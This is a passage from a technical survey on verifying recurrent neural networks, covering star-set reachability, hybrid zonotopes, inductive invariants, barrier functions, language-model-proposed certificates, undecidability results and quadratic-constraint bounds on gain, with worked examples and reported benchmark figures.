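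As with the splits in the previous section, each neuron can double the number of stars at each step, so n hidden neurons can produce 2^{Tn} stars over T steps. An output layer with p ReLU neurons raises this to 2^{Tn+p}. Even two hidden neurons could produce about a trillion stars over 20 steps.

### Merging the pieces

To avoid this growth, a verifier can replace each split with a single larger set. For a neuron whose input v ranges from l to u across zero, Tran and colleagues introduce one new variable y for the output, with three constraints:

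y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u (v − l) / (u − l).

These constraints enclose the two arms of the ReLU in a triangle with area −l u / 2, half the area between the parallel lines in the previous section. The verifier now has one star, however many neurons cross zero, but it has lost the exact relationship between input and output. For v_1 in the example, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.11. Such extra outputs accumulate over the steps, and according to the tutorial for NNV, which includes the star method, more results may come back "unknown" at long horizons.

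Computing the limits l and u also takes time. Finding the tightest limits requires solving two linear programs per neuron, while a rougher estimate from the generators requires none. Tran and colleagues let the user choose the share of neurons that get only the rough estimate.

### How far star sets reach

Tran and colleagues tested the method on small networks that identify a speaker. Each sequence repeated one 40-dimensional input vector up to 20 times, and every copy could vary independently by 0.01 per coordinate. They used 25 input vectors and checked whether the predicted speaker at the last step could change.

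On a small network with one hidden layer, the exact method averaged about 25 seconds per input at 20 steps, but the median was under 0.2 seconds. Ten of the 25 inputs needed only one star at every length reported. The hardest needed 3 stars at 5 steps, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, and its running time rose from 0.05 seconds to 378 seconds. These counts are Fibonacci numbers, so the number of stars grew by about 62% per step, which is far below the worst case but still exponential. At 20 steps, the method was about ten times faster on average than RNSVerify, an earlier exact tool that unrolls the network.

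The table gives the results of the merged version on six other networks. Each network has one or two recurrent layers, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons. Each cell shows how many of the 25 inputs the method certified, with the average time in seconds in brackets. The last column gives the results with rough estimates for every neuron.

| Recurrent neurons | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 20 steps, rough estimates |
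|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (0.02) | 25 (0.03) | 24 (0.05) | 23 (0.08) | 23 (0.05) |
| 2 + 2 | 23 (0.04) | 21 (0.52) | 10 (12.7) | 9 (91.7) | 6 (0.28) |
| 4 | 24 (0.01) | 24 (0.04) | 24 (0.08) | 25 (0.13) | 24 (0.05) |
| 4 + 2 | 22 (0.08) | 20 (0.46) | 18 (2.8) | 18 (14.3) | 15 (0.33) |
| 4 + 4 | 25 (0.07) | 25 (4.2) | 25 (69.8) | 21 (509) | 12 (0.43) |
| 8 | 22 (0.10) | 17 (0.81) | 20 (5.0) | 17 (10.6) | 9 (0.07) |

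Analyzing a network with two layers of four neurons took over 100 times as long at 20 steps as at 10. The method doesn't build an unrolled network, but the star set representing the reachable states still gains variables and constraints at every step. If each input has 40 dimensions, the inputs alone contribute 800 variables by step 20. Using rough estimates cut the time for this network from 509 seconds to less than half a second, but also reduced the number of certified inputs from 21 to 12.

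Across all lengths from 2 to 20 steps, the merged method with the tightest limits certified 2,463 of 2,850 cases, and RnnVerify, Jacoby and colleagues' induction-based tool, certified 2,191. However, on the small network with one hidden layer, RnnVerify certified all 25 inputs at every length, while the exact star method found that 12 of them were not robust at 20 steps. Tran and colleagues also raised the allowed change a hundredfold, to 1, and RnnVerify still certified all 25. This suggests a fault in RnnVerify or in the way they ran it. For one of the disputed inputs, they plot output ranges in which the score of speaker 10 can exceed that of speaker 1. Running a specific input sequence through the network would be more direct evidence. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the difference in certified cases is a poor measure of which method is tighter.

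### Closed loops and backward sets

In the speaker tests, the perturbation set fixed the possible inputs in advance. When a network controls a machine, however, its later inputs depend on how the machine responds to its outputs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models the machine with a second recurrent network and connects the two, so the state at one step determines the state at the next.

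They use hybrid zonotopes to compute a set of pairs (x_1, x_t), where x_1 is a starting state and x_t is the state it leads to at step t. Restricting x_1 to the allowed starting states leaves the values of x_t that form the forward reachable set, and restricting x_t to the bad states leaves the values of x_1 that form the backward one. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) had earlier computed exact backward sets over a single step for neural feedback systems with known linear models.

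Every ReLU whose input range crosses zero adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations to the description. Ten such neurons add ten binary variables, whereas a list of stars could need 2^10 = 1,024 entries. But to check whether the set contains a bad state, the verifier has to solve a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only discrete values such as −1 and 1. In the worst case, the solver has to consider every combination of these values.

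The user can therefore limit the number of binary variables. Zhang and Xu rank the neurons from all layers and steps by the area of their triangles, keep the neurons with the largest triangles exact, and relax the rest. In the two-neuron example, the areas are 0.0247 for v_1 and 0.0065 for v_2, so with a limit of one binary variable, the method would keep v_1 exact and use a triangle for v_2. Raising the limit never enlarges the resulting set, and the set is exact once the limit covers every neuron that crosses zero. The ranking is a heuristic, since a large triangle may have little effect on the final state.

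Zhang and Xu's main experiment models two carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network with 4 units imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates the controller. Zhang and Xu computed forward sets up to step 5, which is four updates of 0.1 seconds after the start. By then nine neurons had crossed zero, so they used nine binary variables to compute the exact set, and two to compute an over-approximation. Plots show the exact sets inside the over-approximations, but the paper gives no run times and no numerical measure of the gap. The experiment shows that the exact calculation is possible at this size, but not how it would perform on larger networks or longer horizons.

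They then chose a small unsafe region and computed all the starting states that lead into it at step 5. Running these states forward gives the unsafe trajectories. They recommend forward sets for proving safety, because the set of starting states is usually much smaller than the range of states a backward calculation has to cover. Backward sets are useful when the proof fails and an engineer needs to know which starting states are responsible.

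The example has no outside disturbance, so the only uncertainty is in the starting state. The result applies to the learned model of the carts, which may differ from real carts.

### The whole sequence at once or one step at a time

In recursive analysis, a verifier computes a simple set that encloses the states at step 1, uses only that set to compute the one for step 2, and repeats this for later steps. In one-shot analysis, the verifier unrolls the network to step t and bounds the final state directly from the original inputs, as *POPQORN* does with backward substitution.

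Suppose the first step copies a number between −1 and 1 into both coordinates of the state, and the second step subtracts one coordinate from the other. The result is always 0. One-shot analysis gives 0, but recursive analysis with boxes gives the range −2 to 2, because the box around the first state allows the two coordinates to differ.

Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) asked in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* whether the one-shot result is always at least as tight. They studied systems of the form x_{t+1} = f(x_t, w_t), where f is a neural network and w_t is a disturbance. A recurrent network has this form, with the hidden state as x_t and the input as w_t.

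The one-shot set provably lies inside the recursive one under two main conditions. The verifier must solve an optimisation problem that encloses each operation of the network separately, without variables that link the enclosures of different layers. It must also describe the sets with the same fixed collection of flat faces in both analyses. Exact mixed-integer methods, linear programs with triangle relaxations, and backward linear bound propagation all qualify.

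The proof compares the two optimisation problems. Any assignment that satisfies the constraints of the whole unrolled network also satisfies those of the recursive analysis. The reverse is false, because the recursive problem allows any state inside the intermediate set, whether or not the inputs can produce it. Each face of the final set comes from a lower bound found by minimisation, and minimising over more assignments can lower this bound but never raise it.

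Chen and colleagues could not find an optimisation problem of the required form for forward linear bound propagation, which pushes linear bounds from the inputs towards the outputs. On a ReLU network that imitates an oscillator with two state variables, this method gave looser boxes when applied in one shot than when applied recursively, and the difference was visible within two steps. The one-shot approach therefore doesn't guarantee a tighter result, even though it uses more computation and a more complete description of the system.

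For the methods that qualify, one-shot analysis can give much tighter boxes than recursive analysis. Chen and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 100 neurons to imitate a controlled cart with a pole balanced on it, in steps of 0.05 seconds. With triangle relaxations, the recursive boxes became too large to be useful within 8 steps, while the one-shot boxes were still informative after 30. One-shot analysis was about 52 times slower over the first 8 steps, taking 161.3 seconds of solver time compared with 3.1 seconds for recursive analysis.

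The relaxation also has to be tight enough to give useful bounds. A second model of the cart used separate networks for the controller and for part of the dynamics, with a disturbance at every step. Chen and colleagues analysed it with backward bound propagation, which takes less computation than linear programming but gives looser bounds. One-shot analysis took 2.22 seconds, compared with 1.01 for step-by-step analysis, and gave tighter boxes, but after only 3 steps the boxes from both methods were too loose to be useful.

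One intermediate option is to unroll as many steps as time and memory allow, enclose the result in a simple set, and start again from that set. Another is to use a set with more faces. On the oscillator, going from four faces to eight narrowed the gap between the two analyses. In the copying example, adding one pair of faces that limits the difference between the coordinates would remove the error. With many state variables, it is hard to know which faces to add.

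Star sets and hybrid zonotopes combine features of both approaches. They advance one step at a time but keep the earlier variables and constraints, which preserves the connection to the original inputs. As a result, they avoid the error of the recursive boxes, but their descriptions continue to grow.

### Beyond the last computed step

A reachable set computed up to step T proves nothing about step T + 1. In Tran and colleagues' exact results for 25 inputs, 4 were not robust at 5 steps, 9 at 10, 6 at 15 and 12 at 20. One input was robust at 5 steps, not at 10, and robust again at 15 and 20. Each check covered only the label at the last step, so an input could pass at a longer length and still fail at a shorter one.

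The calculation gives a starting point for step T + 1, and sometimes it can stop after that step. Suppose the verifier has computed sets S_0 to S_T, each containing every state reachable in one step from the previous set, and finds that S_{T+1} lies inside their union. If the allowed inputs stay the same, no later step can leave the union, so the union is an invariant. If the union contains no bad state, the guarantee holds for every number of steps.

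The verifier may never reach a set that contains the next one. For the neuron with a = 0.5, a start at zero and inputs within 0.01, the first three reachable sets are about ±0.010, ±0.015 and ±0.0175. The sets never exceed ±0.02, but each is slightly larger than the one before, so none contains the next. The verifier has to try a larger set, such as ±0.02. From any state within ±0.02, the next state is at most tanh(0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01) in magnitude, which is just under 0.02, so this set contains every state that can follow from it.

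Zhang, Shinn and colleagues used the same idea to shorten a long calculation. Their network had 7 neurons and ran for 110 steps, imitating an experiment in which a person watches moving dots and then reports their direction. They asked whether the network always chooses the correct direction when the signal stays within a given range, and allowed 100 minutes for each of 30 ranges. They settled 23 of the ranges by propagating exact polyhedra, using interval bounds where those were enough. They then enlarged some of the polyhedra until each contained its own successors, which raised the number to 27.

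On the three remaining ranges, the polyhedra grew to about 100,000 faces within 15 steps because the method stored every face explicitly. NNV uses star sets, which avoid this, and settled all three ranges in about half a second each. However, checking whether one star set contains another requires converting the stars back into the explicit form, so star sets are less convenient for finding invariants.

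These invariants also depended on the inputs staying within one set of limits. The experiment's signal and response phases, each 50 steps long, had different limits, so an invariant for one phase did not apply to the other.

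## Guarantees by induction that hold at every step

A set of states that no allowed step can leave gives a guarantee with no last step. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues write the conditions for such a proof as three formulas. In words, a set I proves that the network never enters a bad state if:

- every allowed starting state lies in I;
- from every state in I, every allowed input leads to another state in I;
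- I contains no bad state.

The state begins in I and no step takes it out, so by induction it is in I at every step. Only one of these conditions involves the network's update, and it concerns a single step. A verifier therefore needs to bound only one copy of the network, however long the network runs.

### The neuron that stores a bit

The neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t + x_t) stores a bit in the sign of its state. Suppose every input lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and let I contain all states of at least 0.7. Because tanh is an increasing function, the lowest possible next state comes from the lowest state in I and the lowest input:

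tanh(2 × 0.7 − 0.3) = tanh(1.1) ≈ 0.80.

This is above 0.7, so no allowed step leaves I, and a neuron that starts at +0.957 stays positive at every later step. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the other bit. Error does not accumulate as it did in the earlier step-by-step calculation, because the check starts from the same set every time.

The property to be proved is often unsuitable as the set. Every run from +0.957 stays positive under these inputs, but "all positive states" fails the one-step check because a state of 0.1 and an input of −0.3 give tanh(−0.1), which is negative. The neuron never gets down to 0.1 from that start, but the check covers every state in the set, reachable or not. The proof needs a smaller set, such as all states above a positive threshold. For inputs of magnitude at most 0.3, any threshold between about 0.311 and 0.908 works.

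How strong can the inputs be? If they can go as low as −d, the states of at least m form an invariant when tanh(2m − d) ≥ m. Applying the inverse function, artanh, to both sides gives

d ≤ 2m − artanh(m).

The slope of the right-hand side is 2 − 1/(1 − m²), which is zero at m = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The largest d is therefore √2 − artanh(1/√2) ≈ 1.414 − 0.881 = 0.533.

This is a limit of the neuron itself as well as of the proof. If d is above 0.533, the inequality fails for every positive m, so a constant input of −d lowers any positive state at each step until it turns negative, which can take many steps. With a constant input of −0.55, a neuron that starts at +0.957 first turns negative at step 26. With −0.534, it takes more than 100 steps. A certificate for 20 steps would be correct in both cases but would not reveal the later sign change.

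The limit applies to opposing inputs that persist. A single input of −1 lowers the state from 0.957 to about 0.72, and the state then recovers if later inputs are zero. A single input must be below about −1.915 to flip the bit.

### Bounds that grow with time

With one neuron, a suitable set is easy to find by hand. Jacoby and colleagues automated the search for ReLU networks in a tool called RnnVerify. It looks for invariants of one fixed form, in which two straight lines in time bound the value that each hidden neuron carries into step t:

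α_l (t − 1) ≤ h_{t−1} ≤ α_u (t − 1).

Both lines start at zero because the hidden state does. The tool turns a single step of the recurrent network into a feedforward network. The previous hidden state becomes an input, bounded only by the two lines. Time becomes another input, between 1 and a maximum T_max. The size of this network doesn't depend on the horizon.

Their running example is a neuron that computes v_t = ReLU(v_{t−1} + x_t), with inputs between −3 and 3. The property is that its output stays below 16 for five steps, and the candidate invariant is that the carried value is at most 3(t − 1). RnnVerify passes two questions to Marabou, a verifier for feedforward networks:

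- Does a step preserve the bound? Adding an input of at most 3 to a value of at most 3(t − 1) gives at most 3t, so it does.
- Does the bound imply the property? At step 5 the output is at most 12 + 3 = 15, so it does.

If the bound fails at a step, the slope α_u is too low and the tool raises it. If the bound holds but doesn't prove the property, the tool lowers the slope. For a single neuron, this is a binary search over α_u.

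The search is harder when a layer has several neurons, because each neuron's bound may depend on the others, so changing one slope can invalidate the rest. RnnVerify therefore chooses all the slopes in a layer together by solving a mixed-integer linear program. The program has constraints for every step from 1 to T_max and can also favour lines that are close together.

So although the proof is by induction, it covers a finite horizon, and some of the invariants hold only up to that horizon. In another example, a second neuron adds up the outputs of the first. Its total can rise by 3t at step t, so it can grow quadratically with time, and no straight line stays above it forever. A line with slope 15 passes the one-step check up to step 5 but fails at step 6, when the total can rise by 18.

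Straight lines are also a poor fit for neurons whose values level off. If a neuron can reach 1 at the first step and never exceeds 1, the upper line needs a slope of at least 1, and by step 20 it allows a carried value of 19. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline in their results at longer horizons to this effect.

They tested the tool on speaker-recognition networks with the same layer sizes as in the star-set experiments, again with 25 repeated inputs and changes of up to 0.01 per coordinate. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs it certified at four of the lengths.

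| Recurrent neurons | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The network with eight neurons in one layer had already dropped to 5 inputs at 3 steps. A likely reason is that each bound has to hold for every combination of values the other seven allow.

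The comparison with unrolling used a separate, smaller network. Up to 20 steps, RnnVerify and the unrolling tool RNSVerify both proved every query. At 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. Induction removes most of the running time that a long horizon adds, at least on a network this small.

In these experiments, "robust" means only that the speaker with the second-highest score cannot overtake the predicted one. The networks distinguish 20 speakers, so the label might still change to one of the other 18. If Tran and colleagues ran the tool with the same queries, this could explain part of the disagreement between its results and those from their exact star sets, though probably not its results for the hundredfold larger change. Their run of the tool on the six larger networks also gave 2,191 proofs instead of 1,919, so something in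 the set-up must have differed.

### Enlarging a set until nothing leaves it

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues don't fix the form of the invariant in advance. In their tests on the seven-neuron network that reports the direction of moving dots, they started from a polyhedron P of reachable states and repeated these steps:

1. Compute every state that can follow from P.
2. If all of them lie inside P, stop, because P is an invariant.
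3. Otherwise, push each face of P outwards just far enough to include the new states, and trim the result to the smallest box around both sets.
4. Give up if P has grown so large that it is no longer safe.

After a failure, they computed the exact set for the next step and tried again from there.

Pushing out the faces is a compromise. Taking the smallest convex set that contains the old and new states would be tighter, but it takes more computation and the sequence of sets might never end, as with the forgetful neuron, whose sets approached ±0.02 without reaching it. Widening, a standard operation in program analysis, forces the sequence to end, for example by dropping constraints, but Zhang and colleagues considered it too coarse for this purpose.

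Of the 23 signal ranges settled without invariants, 19 needed only interval bounds. For three ranges with a very weak signal, the analysis showed that the network can make the wrong choice. An invariant for one phase of the experiment holds however long that phase lasts, so showing the dots for longer would not require a new invariant.

A further test checked whether one strong input in the wrong direction, at one of the first four positions, could overturn the decision. The invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases and took an average of 804 seconds per case, while NNV's exact star sets settled 29 and took about 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a spike disturbs the state considerably. The invariant must also contain the disturbed states, which leaves less room before it includes unsafe ones.

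They also use software with limited numerical precision, about 10⁻⁸ for the optimisation solver, but consider the errors insignificant. A tool that used exact arithmetic could solve variants of the problem but took more than 20 hours.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, borrow their notation from Hoare logic, a system for proving programs correct. They write (φ{N}ψ)_k for the claim that whenever k inputs to the network N satisfy the condition φ, the outputs satisfy ψ. Both conditions can refer to the order of events. For example, they checked whether three inputs that never decrease always lead to the second class. In the small network they tested, only 17.4% of the outputs satisfied the condition.

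Liang and colleagues propagate polyhedra through a fixed number of steps, rather than using invariants as Hoare logic does for loops. Their experiments used sequences of 3 to 6 inputs on networks with random weights, and they leave unbounded lengths to future work. They contribute a richer language for stating properties, which could also be useful with an inductive method.

### Barrier functions

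A barrier function avoids the long lists of faces that slowed the moving-dots calculations, because it defines the whole set with one inequality. It assigns a number B(h) to each state, and the invariant is the set where B(h) ≥ 0. The conditions become:

- B(h) ≥ 0 for every starting state;
- B(h) < 0 for every bad state;
- if B(h) ≥ 0, then B is also at least 0 at every possible next state.

For the neuron that stores a bit, B(h) = h − 0.7 satisfies them.

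A circle solves the earlier problem of the rotating square, which shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step. Let B(s) = 2 − s_1² − s_2², which is zero on the circle through the corners of the starting square. Each step brings the state closer to the centre, so it never leaves the circle. The state stays inside even if a disturbance of length 0.14 is added at every step, because 0.9 × √2 + 0.14 is less than √2.

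The circle works because a rotation leaves it unchanged. For a trained network, nobody knows a suitable shape in advance. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a way to learn one. A neural network serves as B and is trained on sampled states to satisfy the conditions. The conditions are proved only if an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, then shows that no state violates them.

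### Certificates proposed by a language model

A good guess helps in this kind of search, and it can come from any source if a sound program checks it. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the certificate's formula. The system tests the formula on sampled states, then sends each condition to an SMT solver or to Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a formal proof. The language model also writes the Lean proofs, but it can't change the statement it has to prove. When a candidate fails, the model receives the counterexample or error messages and tries again, up to five candidates in total.

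One example has two state variables that change continuously, so the condition on the next state becomes a condition on the rate of change of B. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed B(x) = 1 − x_1² − x_2² together with a controller. Solvers confirmed three of the four conditions within 30 seconds each. The fourth, that B increases everywhere on the boundary circle, contains a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time. Lean accepted the model's third proof attempt, which shows that B increases there at a rate of at least 0.3.

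The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, which covered both stability and safety. The first proposal was enough for 63 problems. The system verified 57 with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone, so the two kinds of checker complement each other. Solvers were much faster on polynomial systems, while Lean proved conditions that the solvers couldn't settle, involving functions such as cosine.

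A bad proposal wastes time but can't produce a false guarantee unless the checker is wrong. Solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions in the successful certificates, and Lean did not recheck their results, so a fault in a solver could cause a false certificate to be accepted.

It is also unclear how well the approach would work on trained recurrent networks. Most of the benchmark comes from the control literature, and only 25 of the 105 problems have five or more state variables. A network with 64 hidden neurons has 64 state variables, and its learned weights contain no obvious formula for a language model to recognise.

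### Why no algorithm settles every case

All these searches can fail on a safe network. Better algorithms can make such failures rarer, but no algorithm can eliminate them for networks that compute exactly. This follows from a result in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, where Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved that a finite recurrent network can simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Their network had fewer than 100,000 neurons, and a year later they reduced the number to about 1,000 in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*.

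The neurons in these networks use an activation function σ that leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises lower values to 0 and reduces higher values to 1. All weights and states are fractions. Since the number of neurons is fixed, the unlimited memory has to fit into the digits of their states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a single hidden neuron can store a stack, a list in which only the top entry is accessible.

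To do this, write the list as a number q in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. The stack operations are then simple arithmetic:

- the top entry is σ(4q − 2), which here is σ(1.4375) = 1;
- removing the top entry changes q to 4q − 2 × (top entry) − 1, which here is 0.4375, the code for 0, 1;
- adding an entry b changes q to q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.

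Two such stacks can represent the machine's memory tape, one for each side of its current position.

Suppose one neuron stays at 0 while the simulated machine runs and switches to 1 when the machine halts. "This neuron stays at 0 forever" is a safety property with an unbounded horizon, one starting state and no disturbance. An algorithm that gave the right answer for every such network could decide whether any computer program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If the machine halts, running the network will eventually show it, so every sound method must fail to prove the property for some networks where it is true.

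Even in those cases, the set of all reachable states is an invariant, but no general procedure can find and check a description of it. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) lists other undecidable questions of this kind, such as whether two recurrent language models are equivalent. A particular network can still be easy to verify, as with the neuron that stores a bit, whose proof took one line.

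### What changes with finite precision

The simulation assumes that the network computes with unlimited precision and can take any number of steps between one input symbol and the next. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes both assumptions as unrealistic. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) shows that a tanh network with bounded precision and one step per symbol can recognise only the languages that a finite-state automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can recognise.

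The assumption about time is less of an obstacle for certificates, because a guarantee with an unbounded horizon covers a network that runs for ever, perhaps on a constant input, which gives the simulated machine all the steps it needs. The assumption about precision fails on real hardware. Standard single-precision numbers have 24 significant bits, and each stack entry uses two, so one neuron can hold only about 12 entries. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) likewise notes that storing a whole tape in individual neurons would quickly exceed the limits of the hardware.

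A network with n neurons of p bits each has at most 2^{np} states. In principle, an algorithm could follow every possible transition until it found no new states, so every safety question about such a network is decidable. One 32-bit neuron has about 4.3 billion possible states, which a computer can check. But 64 such neurons have 2²⁰⁴⁸, or about 10⁶¹⁶, which is too many to search exhaustively. Practical verifiers will continue to return "unknown" for some safe networks.

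An invariant with some slack can also tolerate rounding errors. For the neuron with inputs within 0.3, the proof requires a next state of at least 0.7, and exact arithmetic gives at least 0.80. The invariant therefore holds for any number of steps even with a rounding error of up to 0.1 at each one, and the actual error in single precision is below a millionth. At the limiting input of −0.533 there is no slack, so rounding could affect whether the neuron keeps its stored bit.

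## Quadratic constraints and bounds on total amplification

An invariant confines the state to a set, but it doesn't measure how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs. Control engineers often use the ℓ2 gain for this. They define the size of a signal as the square root of the sum of its squared values over all steps. The gain is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size when the network's state starts at zero. If the gain is at most 2, the size of the output signal is never more than twice that of the input signal, however long the network runs.

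To prove such a bound, one assigns a number to each state and examines a single step, much as with the barrier functions of the previous section.

### The network as a feedback loop

Matrices are easy to analyse and activation functions are not, so the method separates them. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the network as a linear system connected in a loop with its activation functions. With this report's symbols, the equations are:

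h_{t+1} = A h_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t

v_t = C_1 h_t + D_11 w_t + D_12 x_t

y_t = C_2 h_t + D_21 w_t + D_22 x_t

w_t = φ(v_t)

The vector v_t holds the inputs to the activation functions and w_t holds their outputs. For a standard recurrent network without biases, the first two equations reduce to h_{t+1} = w_t and v_t = W_h h_t + W_x x_t. The linear part can also include a machine that the network controls.

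A finite gain implies that zero input produces zero output, which is usually false for a network with biases. Researchers usually fix this by measuring every signal from its value at an equilibrium of the network. Shifted this way, tanh and ReLU still pass through zero and have slopes between 0 and 1, but the shifted ReLU can lose the sign properties that make ReLU networks easier to certify. The loop also cannot represent the products in an LSTM, because each of its activation functions acts on one number at a time.

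### Replacing the curve with an inequality

Suppose an activation function passes through zero and its slope is always between 0 and 1, as with tanh and ReLU. Its output w then lies between 0 and its input v. This means that w and v − w never have opposite signs, so

w (v − w) ≥ 0.

For w = tanh(v) with v = 1, the product w(v − w) is 0.762 × 0.238 ≈ 0.18. For v = −1, both factors are negative and the product is the same. An inequality such as w(v − w) ≥ 0 is a quadratic constraint. It is a relaxation because it replaces the curve with the whole region between the horizontal axis and the line w = v.

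The lines that *POPQORN* fits around a curve depend on the range of v, so the verifier has to recompute them at every step. The quadratic constraint holds for every v, so the same inequality applies at all steps.

The slope condition also applies to any two points on the curve. Two neurons i and j with the same activation function therefore satisfy

(w_i − w_j)(v_i − v_j − (w_i − w_j)) ≥ 0.

The two points can also come from one neuron at two different steps, or in two different runs, which leads to bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

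### From one step to every step

The proof uses a storage function V(h) = h′Ph, where h′ is the transpose of h. The symmetric matrix P must be positive semidefinite, which means that V is never negative. We can think of V as energy stored in the state. The aim is to show that at every step

V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t) + |y_t|² ≤ γ² |x_t|².

In words, the increase in stored energy plus the energy of the output is at most γ² times the energy of the input.

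The difficulty is that h_{t+1} and y_t depend on w_t, which is a nonlinear function of v_t. The method therefore treats w_t as a free variable and uses the quadratic constraints to exclude impossible values. It gives each neuron i a weight m_i ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and requires

V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t) + |y_t|² − γ² |x_t|² + Σ_i m_i w_i (v_i − w_i) ≤ 0

for all vectors h_t, w_t and x_t, including combinations that no run can produce. In a real run the last sum is at least zero, so the inequality remains true without it. What remains is the desired inequality for one step.

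The left side is a quadratic expression in the entries of h_t, w_t and x_t, so it equals z′Lz, where z stacks the three vectors and L is a symmetric matrix. This is at most zero for every z exactly when L has no positive eigenvalue, which reduces the requirement for all states and inputs to a single condition on L.

Now add the one-step inequalities for steps 0 to T − 1. Each V(h_t) in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

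V(h_T) − V(h_0) + Σ_t |y_t|² ≤ γ² Σ_t |x_t|².

If the network starts at zero, V(h_0) is zero, and V(h_T) is never negative. Therefore

Σ_t |y_t|² ≤ γ² Σ_t |x_t|².

This argument does not depend on T, so γ bounds the gain over every horizon. If the network starts from a different state h_0, the same inequality holds with the constant V(h_0) added to the right-hand side.

A solver can find P and the multipliers by minimising γ². The entries of L depend linearly on P, the multipliers and γ², so this minimisation is a semidefinite program. Such programs are convex, so the solver can find the smallest γ that this form of storage function and these constraints allow, though the true gain may be lower. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that if L has only negative eigenvalues, the state also returns to zero from any start once the inputs are zero.

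Solvers work with rounded numbers, but their results are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can take the reported P, multipliers and γ and test the eigenvalues of L with more precise arithmetic.

### A check by hand

For the neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(0.5 h_t + x_t), take the new state as the output, so that y_t = w_t = h_{t+1}. Choose V(h) = h², a multiplier of 4 and γ = 2. The left side of the requirement is then

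w² − h² + w² − 4x² + 4w(0.5h + x − w).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

−(w − h)² − (w − 2x)²,

which is never positive. The gain of this neuron is therefore at most 2 over every horizon. No smaller bound is possible, because a long run of small constant inputs moves the state to almost twice the input. The factor of 1.155 that an earlier section gave for this neuron applies only to the final state, while the gain covers all the outputs together.

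The storage function also accounts for the starting state. If the neuron starts at 0.957 and receives no input, the storage function bounds the sum of its squared outputs by 0.957² ≈ 0.92. The actual sum is about 0.26.

With a = 2 the neuron has no finite gain. A single tiny input moves the state from zero to a nonzero resting value, so the sum of squared outputs grows without bound while the sum of squared inputs stays fixed. The semidefinite program correctly finds no solution here.

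### What else is true of ReLU

The constraint w(v − w) ≥ 0 holds for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. ReLU also satisfies three stronger conditions:

- w ≥ 0, because the output is never negative;
- w ≥ v, because the output is never below the input;
- w(w − v) = 0, because the output equals either zero or the input.

The third condition is an equation, so its multiplier can have either sign. The first two are linear, whereas the proof needs quadratic expressions. Multiplying nonnegative quantities in pairs solves this. For any two neurons i and j,

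w_i w_j ≥ 0, w_i (w_j − v_j) ≥ 0, (w_i − v_i)(w_j − v_j) ≥ 0.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues computed gain bounds for a network with two ReLUs, four state variables, three inputs and three outputs. General slope constraints gave a bound of 34.4, and adding the ReLU conditions reduced it to 7.56.

Quadratic constraints can't describe ReLU completely, because reversing the signs of both v and w leaves every product unchanged. Any quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies therefore also holds for the flipped ReLU, −ReLU(−v), which passes negative numbers and blocks positive ones. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* that this sign ambiguity is the only one for a layer of ReLUs. The ambiguity matters more for a single neuron, because the identity function w = v agrees with ReLU when v is positive and with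 the flipped ReLU when v is negative, so it satisfies every quadratic constraint on a single ReLU at a single step.

### Constraints that connect different steps

For example, the neuron h_{t+1} = ReLU(−2h_t + x_t) has a gain of 1 if it starts at zero. Its state is never negative, so the feedback can only lower the input to the ReLU. The new state is therefore at most x_t if x_t is positive, and zero otherwise.

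Yet constraints on one step at a time can't prove any finite gain for this neuron. The identity function satisfies the same one-step constraints as ReLU, so a certificate based on them would also have to hold with the identity in place of ReLU. The update would then be h_{t+1} = −2h_t + x_t, and after a single disturbance the state would double in size at every step.

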